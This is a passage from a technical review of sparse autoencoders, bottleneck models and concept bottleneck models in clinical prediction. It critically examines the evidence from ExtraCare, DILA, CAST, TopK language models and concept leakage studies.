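The label-axis difference is the average relevance of codes in the high-effect groups minus the average in the low-effect groups. The domain-axis difference is the same calculation with the facility score. Calibration error is the average distance between each group's actual and ideal scores. For example, the ideal scores for the group that should transfer between clinics are 1 for relevance and 0 for facility.

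ExtraCare did better on all three measures, most clearly on the label axis. It gained only two points on the domain axis, although its domain classifier and residual are meant to separate out differences between facilities.

The anchors come from patients' charts and diagnosis rates, so they measure whether an explanation is clinically grounded, not whether it agrees with the model's computation. A program that never ran the predictor could place every past diagnosis in the high-effect groups and get a label-axis difference near 100%. It could also sort codes by the facility score and do very well on the domain axis. If a model ignored a patient's recorded kidney failure, a faithful explanation would put that code in a low-effect group and score lower as a result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a code's relevance to the patient does not establish that it caused the prediction.

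The result for calibration error also depends on the threshold of 0.05. When they repeated the calculation for ExtraCare with other thresholds, the error was 57% at 0.04, 40% at 0.06 and 61% at 0.07, all worse than the regular SAE's 37%. They describe the grouping as stable between 0.05 and 0.06, but moving from 0.05 to 0.06 is enough to remove ExtraCare's advantage. Its five-point lead at 0.05 is therefore weak evidence. These figures don't show that the regular SAE is better, because its error might also change with its own threshold, and the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same patients.

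They then asked judges to compare the two SAE explanations for the same patient, shown anonymously and in random order. A language model chose ExtraCare's in 68% of 300 cases, and two human evaluators with medical training chose it in 64% of 25 cases. The language model result is much too strong to be chance, but the human sample is small. If each case counts once, 64% is 16 out of 25, and random choices would favour ExtraCare in at least 16 cases about 11% of the time.

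The judges scored how well each of the four groups fitted its intended role, how medically coherent the codes were, and how clearly the two axes differed. These qualities are reasonable in a summary for a clinician, but they also favour a model trained to separate label and domain information. The paper states that the rubric is meant to assess organisation and ease of auditing, "not to certify causal correctness" of individual codes.

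The comparison also does not isolate the effect of joint training. The protocol does not describe the regular SAE as fitted to the same frozen predictor. It also scores the regular SAE's codes from their activations and reconstructions, but ExtraCare's from ablation. This kind of choice made a large difference in Yeo and colleagues' deletion tests. Some of ExtraCare's advantage could therefore come from its scoring method, which a post hoc SAE could also use.

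### Removing the residual

Hu and colleagues ran the most informative test of ExtraCare's design for another purpose. They wanted to know whether z contributes to predictions or only lets a classifier recognise the domain. For each target patient, they subtracted z from v and gave the result to the unchanged head. Since v − z = αv̂, this amounts to a substitution test with a rescaled reconstruction. It is usually more lenient than feeding in v̂ itself, because α corrects for shrinkage, as it did for Mrs Hale.

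They measured recall at 5, the share of a patient's actual next diagnoses that are among the model's five most likely predictions. Recall fell from 79.9% to 66.3% in mental health clinics and from 77.1% to 68.4% in school-based health centres. It also fell in the other three kinds of clinic.

The paper also gives the average predicted probabilities of four codes in mental health clinics.

| Diagnosis code | Connection with the domain | With z | Without z |
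|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension (I10) | Low | 31.2% | 32.9% |
| Cutaneous mycobacterial infection (A31.1) | Low | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| Unspecified anxiety disorder (F41.9) | High | 27.4% | 20.8% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder (F41.1) | High | 25.1% | 15.9% |

Hu and colleagues read these results as support for the design. In their view, z contains facility-specific variation, the head uses it, and removing it mainly alters the predictions that depend on the facility. The four codes fit this reading, but they are a small sample from one kind of clinic.

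The same results show that the head relies on information outside the scaled reconstruction. The two readings are compatible, since the information in z may well be specific to the facility. But a feature list describes only v̂, and removing z lowered the predicted chance of generalised anxiety disorder by more than a third. A clinician in a mental health clinic who read only the active features would miss whatever in z had raised that prediction.

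The result also weakens an earlier analysis in the paper. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict diagnoses from z and from the vectors of an encoder without adaptation, then compared the two sets of weights. The cosine similarity was below 0.1, so they concluded that z carries little information about the diagnoses. But different weights show only that the two classifiers use different directions, and the one trained on z could still be accurate. Removing z lowers recall by 13.6 points, so z probably contains information that helps predict diagnoses.

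Some of the fall could have occurred because αv̂ may be an unfamiliar input to the head, which had always received v with z included. Removing any vector of the same length might therefore do some damage, and removing a random one would have been a useful control. The experiment also lacks a post hoc SAE for comparison, so we can't tell whether joint training made the fall smaller.

### ExtraCare and the claim against post hoc SAEs

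The separation that Hu and colleagues blame for the bias remains under joint training, because in a side branch the prediction loss still influences W only by shaping v. Some separation can be useful, though. Bricken and colleagues point out that their SAE was trained without using the features' effects on the model's output, so they could later use those effects to check the features. ExtraCare keeps this advantage for diagnoses, at least for W. But if the domain loss also trains W, a feature's effect on the domain classifier is partly a result of the SAE's training, which makes it less useful as an independent check.

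Their other reason is that cross-entropy loss can favour neurons that respond to several features. They had tried to make a language model's own neurons sparse during training, even allowing only one to be active at a time, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with an example of one on–off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron marks one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for either of two features, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. Both ExtraCare and post hoc SAEs learn their dictionaries using squared reconstruction error, which does not necessarily favour this kind of merging.

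The label-axis result comes closest to supporting the claim. ExtraCare's high-effect codes matched patients' past and future diagnoses more often than the regular SAE's. But the regular SAE's difference was still 36 percentage points in the right direction, which would be surprising if its explanations had little to do with patients' records. The paper does not report whether training ExtraCare from another random start produces the same features, so it does not establish whether joint training makes explanations less dependent on the SAE's parameters.

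Hu and colleagues have released their code, so a direct test would take little work. One would freeze ExtraCare's trained encoder and head, fit a post hoc SAE with 256 features and similar sparsity to the same vectors, and run the residual and ablation tests on both SAEs. This would show whether training the dictionary alongside the encoder helps. Repeating the test on an encoder trained without the reconstruction and domain losses would show whether the joint losses make v easier to explain. The claim would gain support if the jointly trained SAE preserved the head's predictions better in either comparison. As published, ExtraCare is evidence that an SAE side branch can help a model adapt to new hospitals, but not that post hoc explanations are biased or that joint training removes the bias.

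## Models whose predictions pass through the sparse layer

ExtraCare's head takes all of v as input, so its feature list can omit part of what drives a prediction. A joint bottleneck avoids this by giving the head only the sparse code s. Because the encoder, sparse layer and head are trained together, the explanation describes a new model rather than one a hospital already has.

### Exact contributions

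If the head is linear, the logit of a bottleneck model is

z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where sⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼ is its weight in the head and b is a constant. Suppose such a model has units for kidney failure, respiratory failure and heart rhythm, with weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and a constant of −0.9. Mrs Hale's code is (1.2, 0.5, 0), so her logit is

z = −0.9 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = −0.9 + 1.08 + 0.30 = 0.48

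and her predicted chance of heart failure is 62%. Setting the kidney unit to zero lowers the logit by exactly 1.08 and the chance to 35%. With the post hoc SAE, 0.2 of her logit came from no feature, but here nothing is left over.

Any linear head gives exact contributions, so a bottleneck is worth building only if its units are easier to interpret than the original coordinates. Her original model also had a linear head, and the two coordinates of v contributed exactly 1.3 and 0.2 to its logit. Those numbers don't help a clinician, because nobody knows what the coordinates mean.

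The sum also doesn't show how the encoder computed 1.2 for the kidney unit. As in the earlier deletion example, her other diagnoses may also activate this unit. If deleting 584.9 lowers its activation only to 0.7, then 0.63 of the 1.08 remains without any kidney diagnosis in the chart. Reading "kidney failure: 1.08" would therefore mislead a clinician about which diagnoses produced the number, even though it is the correct value for the head.

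A second training run could produce different units, as refitting a post hoc SAE can. But the second run would also produce a different predictor, so the instability would be in the model rather than the explanation, and each set of contributions would be correct for its own model.

### Three designs and their dense routes

Takahashi and colleagues built sparse layers into language models from the start of training. In medicine, DILA and CAST use an SAE while training a predictor, but in both, information can reach the prediction without passing through the sparse code.

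| Design | Order of training | What the sparse code does not carry |
|---|---|---|
| TopK language models | Sparse layers and model together | Nothing at the sparse layers, but two dense layers follow them |
| DILA | Language model, then SAE, then the SAE and predictor together | The dense word vectors that the decision layer reads |
| CAST | SAE first, then frozen while the predictor trains | Everything except the features that CAST suppresses |

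### TopK language models

Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 or 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The hidden state at each token has 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, and every layer except the last two keeps only the 64 largest. They phase this limit in gradually. Let m be a list with a 1 for each of the 64 largest entries and a 0 for the rest. The layer's output is

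y = αf(x) + (1 − α)(f(x) ⊙ m)

where f is an activation function such as ReLU and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The value of α falls from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. Halfway through that period, the 64 largest entries pass at full strength and the others at half strength.

The table compares the largest TopK model with a dense model of the same depth and width.

| Test | Dense | TopK | Guessing |
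|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out training text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 | – |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 11.73 | 21.98 | – |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 38.8% | 35.1% | – |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% | about 25% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
| WinoGrande, resolving a pronoun | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |
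| OpenBookQA, science questions | 25.4% | 27.8% | 25% |

On ARC-Easy, the TopK model lost most of the dense model's advantage over guessing, which is hard to reconcile with Takahashi and colleagues' conclusion that the sparsity does not materially degrade performance. The TopK model did about as well as the dense model mainly on tests where the dense model was close to guessing. Extra width makes up for some of the loss. The TopK model with 2,048 numbers per token had about the same perplexity on held-out text as a dense model with 1,024 (11.63 and 11.76), but the smaller dense model still scored 56.3% on ARC-Easy.

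The two dense layers at the end also help. In an eight-layer model, they lowered perplexity from 19.4 to 16.1, compared with 14.7 for a fully dense model. Predictions still pass through the sparse code, but the dense layers add nonlinear computation between the last sparse code and the output, so the contributions of the sparse units no longer add up exactly to the logit.

Takahashi and colleagues measured readability by token entropy, or how widely each unit's activation spreads over the vocabulary. Lower entropy means that a unit responds to fewer tokens. Entropy was 6 to 7 in the sparse layers and mostly higher in the dense model, at about 9.4 in the earliest layers and 8 to 9 near the output. However, a unit that is zero for most tokens will tend to score low whatever it represents. The researchers also compared the sparse units with the dense model's ordinary neurons rather than with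 the obvious alternative, a post hoc SAE fitted to that model.

They also added a large constant to one unit at every token to test whether single units affect the output. After the prompt "Once upon a time", raising a "work" unit produced a story about a power plant and its engines, and raising a "number" unit produced a barely coherent string of number words. These examples show that the units influence the text, but the experiment did not use a random direction as a control.

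The clearest advantage is that a unit keeps its position throughout training, so Takahashi and colleagues could follow the "work" unit across checkpoints without matching the features of separately fitted SAEs. The unit responded to "work" only in the lower layers for roughly the first 1,000 steps, and later in nearly all layers.

### DILA: sparse attention over dense vectors

In *DILA*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) assigned diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes, the same task as in their work on AutoCodeDL. They fitted an SAE to the word vectors of a language model that others had already trained for this task, then trained the SAE and the predictor together.

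For each diagnosis code, DILA has a column of weights A that links the sparse features to that code. A word with sparse code s gets the score

s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + …

The softmax function turns the scores of all the words in the note into attention weights that add up to 1. The decision layer then receives the average of the words' dense vectors, weighted by attention. Suppose a note contains only the words "creatinine" and "discharged", with scores of 2 and 0 for kidney failure. Their attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The sparse features fully explain why "creatinine" gets most of the attention, but the decision layer's input comes mostly from that word's dense vector, which can contain anything the language model stored there.

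In the joint phase, the SAE's loss has a weight of only one millionth in the total loss. The prediction loss therefore probably has the most influence on the SAE's encoder, and the features could come to describe the word vectors less accurately.

Wu and colleagues tested faithfulness by zeroing the weights that connect a note's active features to its most probable code. On average, that code's probability fell by 0.954 and no other code changed. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered that code's probability by 0.953, but changed the other codes by a total of 21.7. No other code changed in the first test because each code has its own column of weights. If every active feature loses its weight, every word also gets equal attention. The test therefore shows that the prediction depends on where the model attends, but not that any one feature is a reason for it.

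The evidence on readability is better. Two medical experts saw five text snippets, four of which activated the same feature, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded for 67% and 69% of DILA's features, compared with 43% and 42% of the units in an ordinary attention layer. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In another test, they chose which of two sets of diagnosis codes belonged to a feature and were right 73% and 69% of the time.

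Many of the experts' errors in the second test arose because the model had learned a wrong association. For example, DILA had linked the code for athlete's foot with ovarian cancer, and the code for injecting platelet inhibitors with trisomy disorders. After Wu and colleagues removed incorrect links for the platelet code, false positives fell from 164 to 158, while false negatives rose from 66 to 68. The gain was tiny, but the weights let them find and change a specific error.

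DILA performed about as well as PLM-ICD, a dense model of similar design that Wu and colleagues retrained for comparison. F1 pooled over all codes was 54.9% for DILA and 54.6% for PLM-ICD, while AUC averaged over codes was 91.7% and 92.5%, respectively. The comparison favored DILA, though, because its language model had already been trained on the coding task and PLM-ICD's had not. The published version of PLM-ICD, which was trained with larger batches, has an F1 of 59.6%.

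### CAST: removing artefacts before the head

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) uses an SAE to decide which signals a predictor may not rely on. Hospital notes contain line breaks, section markers and placeholders for patients' names, which can correlate with outcomes for reasons unrelated to health. The paper's method, CAST, removes such signals from the word vectors during fine-tuning.

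For CAST, Mu and Chen first fit SAEs to two medical language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, using 200,000 notes. A separate language model then labels each feature three times. CAST suppresses a feature only if all three labels describe it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality. It subtracts the contributions of those features from each word's vector, as in the AutoCodeDL deletion test, and trains the later layers and the head on what remains. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the SAE still fits the vectors it receives. The rest of each vector still reaches the head, so CAST is not a bottleneck.

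The task was to predict death within 30 days of discharge, which occurred for about 3.7% of the 49,832 notes. Mu and Chen's main comparison covers eight combinations of language model, layer and SAE type. CAST had a higher AUC than ordinary fine-tuning in five of them, and the gain was statistically significant in four. The largest gain was from 0.832 to 0.858. But deleting the artefacts from the text before training gave 0.855 in the same setting, so most of that gain did not require an SAE. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more informative when an outcome is rare, did not improve significantly in any of the eight.

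In a separate ablation, blocking artefact features improved predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. This suggests that the effect depends on which features are blocked.

One of the baselines is more informative about bottlenecks than CAST is. It freezes the language model and the SAE, adds up each feature's activations over the note, and trains a linear classifier on the totals, so the whole prediction passes through a post hoc sparse code. Its AUC was 0.006 to 0.077 lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning across all eight combinations. Freezing the language model could explain part of the difference. But another baseline, which also froze the model and trained a linear classifier on dense vectors after removing the artefacts, beat the sparse classifier in all eight combinations too. The two baselines combine words into a note differently,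 so the sparse code may not account for the whole gap between them. Still, the comparison suggests that passing a prediction through an existing SAE lowers accuracy. Joint training might reduce the loss, because the sparse layer could adapt to the task.

CAST also estimates how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the logit along that feature's direction. For 30 notes, Mu and Chen compared these estimates with the exact change in the logit after removing each feature. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.976, but the average error was 38% of the average effect. In a bottleneck with a linear head, the estimates would equal the exact changes.

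Even an exact number would not have corrected the labels. Mu and Chen list one feature that raises predicted mortality as "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease. Their longer description of it is worsening or new symptoms, and their example passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage. That reads like the standard advice in a discharge letter on when to call a doctor. In the longer list, the feature with the largest upward effect on predicted mortality responds to a soft abdomen, which is usually a normal finding.

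### Bottlenecks with named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids labelling units afterwards by fixing their names in advance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as a concept encoder followed by a classifier head. Each training case comes with labels for a set of concepts as well as for the outcome. The encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the head predicts the outcome from them. In joint training, the loss is

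prediction loss + λ × concept loss

In *MVP-CBM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a model for medical images, including photographs of skin lesions. Doctors or a language model first list concepts under headings such as colour (for example, "uniformly tan"), border and shape. The model compares each concept's text with image features from several layers of a vision model and combines the results into one score per concept. It uses several layers because some concepts show up more strongly in layers before the last. For example, the seventh layer responded more to a pattern of blood vessels in the skin than the ninth or eleventh did.

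A linear head then turns the concept scores into a diagnosis, so each concept's contribution to the logit can be computed exactly. The model trains on the diagnosis and concept labels together, with a penalty that limits how many layers and concepts are active. Of the medical designs in this section, it is the closest to a joint bottleneck, although its units come from a predefined list of concepts.

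The list of concepts can also be incomplete. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, point out that accuracy may fall when the outcome depends on something the list omits. Developers can add a side channel that carries the missing information to the head, but then the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. An SAE can find concepts that nobody listed, but its reconstruction loss does not favor those that matter for the outcome.

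### Concept leakage

Suppose the kidney unit in a concept bottleneck has to be above 0.5 for patients with kidney failure and below 0.5 for everyone else. The encoder gives patients with kidney failure a value of 0.9 if their heart rhythm suggests later heart failure, and 0.7 if it does not. The unit still identifies kidney failure correctly in every patient. But if the head gives the unit a weight of 10, these values contribute 9 and 7 to the logit, and that difference of 2 can move a predicted chance from 27% to 73%. In the explanation, the difference would appear to come from the kidneys, although it came from the heart rhythm.

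Researchers call this concept leakage. Joint training encourages it because the prediction loss falls whenever a unit carries more information about the outcome, whatever the unit's name. The concept loss pulls the other way, but a small rise in it may be worth a larger fall in the prediction loss. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the outcome as

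I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, Ĉ is the unit's activation, C is the true concept and Y is the outcome. If kidney failure were equally common in patients with and without later heart failure, C would reveal nothing about Y, and anything Ĉ revealed would be leakage.

Checking that the concepts are accurate doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper tests for such leakage by training a linear classifier on only the concepts least related to the outcome. If the learned values of these concepts predict the outcome better than their true values do, the learned values must contain extra information.

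*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of concept bottleneck models for images, measured leakage in four designs. Zero leakage means the predicted concepts carry no information beyond their true values.

| Design | Extra information about the outcome | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
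| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The figures come from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable. The energy-based model's near-perfect leakage score is also weak evidence in its favor, because the model predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts. Training it to predict the outcome therefore creates no pressure for the concepts to leak, and the concepts don't help explain the prediction. A leakage score is useful only alongside a check that the prediction passes through the concepts.

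*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites 2021 work in which joint training caused significant leakage even when the concepts were explicitly decorrelated. The survey describes several remedies. One is to add unnamed units, on the theory that concepts leak because the bottleneck is too small for everything the task requires. These units can carry the extra information, but they create a side channel. Removing that channel by restricting the head to the named concepts substantially worsens performance in some of these models, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

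Other remedies separate each concept's information before encoding it, or train the model in stages. If the concept encoder is trained first and then frozen, the prediction loss cannot add outcome information to it. The encoder's scores might still vary with the outcome by accident, and a head trained later could use that variation. Rounding each unit to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 in the kidney example, but also any real difference in severity.

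El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, suggest a stricter way to tie names to a sparse code. Each concept gets its own block of ten numbers, which are zero when the concept is absent and take the same learned values whenever it is present, so the block carries no information about a case beyond whether the concept is present. They fitted this code to a frozen image generator's representations of about 1,500 text prompts. Replacing the block for one hair colour with the block for another changed the hair correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. But someone has to supply the concepts for each case, and no prediction passes through the code.

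Units labelled only after training can also leak. A unit in a sparse joint bottleneck might respond mostly to patients with kidney failure and be labelled accordingly, while its exact value also reflects their heart rhythm. A post hoc SAE can inherit such a mixture from v, but its own loss doesn't reward adding outcome information to a feature. The separation that Hu and colleagues criticise therefore gives some protection against leakage.

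### Frozen and jointly trained encoders

Rathod, Amrutkar and colleagues (2026), in *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction*, describe three ways to train an autoencoder on small tables of clinical data. It can train on reconstruction alone and then stay frozen, train on a weighted sum of reconstruction and prediction losses, or start with a pretrained encoder and fine-tune it for prediction. None of these methods produces a sparse code. For heart disease, the autoencoder compresses 13 measurements into 8 numbers, and no penalty pushes any of them to zero.

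The study does not show which option predicts better, because an automatic search chose whether to freeze the encoder, along with other settings, and the published scores do not separate the two options. The scores are for ensembles, which average the autoencoder's prediction with another network's. For heart disease, the best ensemble had an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.900 for a random forest, a standard method based on decision trees. For diabetes, the best ensemble scored 0.845 and a support vector machine, another standard method, scored 0.860. None of the differences that Rathod and colleagues tested was statistically significant, but their test could not have produced a significant result with five rounds of cross-validation.

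Their explanations also leave out part of the model. They explain an ensemble of an autoencoder and another network using only the other network, because they cannot attribute the autoencoder's code directly to individual measurements. A doctor reading the explanation would therefore not see the autoencoder's contribution to the prediction.

Outside tabular medicine, joint training improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in another. In *Diffusion-RarePHM*, a study of machine faults, training the encoder and head together gave an average F1 of 98.2% over five runs, compared with 93.8% for a new head on a frozen encoder. In *SwinCVS*, a study of surgical video, the version with a frozen encoder outperformed the jointly trained one. The researchers suggest that freezing the encoder reduced overfitting and made training simpler. Neither study used a sparse layer or tested explanations.

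*Contrasting Global and Patient‐Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* describes an autoencoder that learns from reconstruction and the clinical outcome together, so that its code prioritizes measurements related to the outcome. This is a reason for joint training other than accuracy. The code is not sparse either, but Hu and colleagues have the same aim for ExtraCare.

### Choosing between a bottleneck and a post hoc SAE

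A bottleneck model doesn't help a hospital audit a predictor already in use, because it is a different model. Training it to imitate the existing predictor would bring their predictions closer, but the two models could still compute those predictions differently.

A team building a new predictor could accept a small loss of accuracy to get contributions that need no approximation, especially if clinicians will review individual predictions. The size of that loss for patient records is unknown, because the results on hospital notes come from an SAE that was not trained with the predictor, and the TopK results come from language models that lost far more on some tests than on others.

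The team would also need to show that the units' labels are accurate. It could train a dense model and a bottleneck on the same records, fit a post hoc SAE to the dense model, compare the two models' accuracy, and run the entry-deletion test described earlier on both. None of the medical studies described here makes this comparison. Without it, a bottleneck's advantage is certain only for the last step of the computation, from the sparse code to the prediction.
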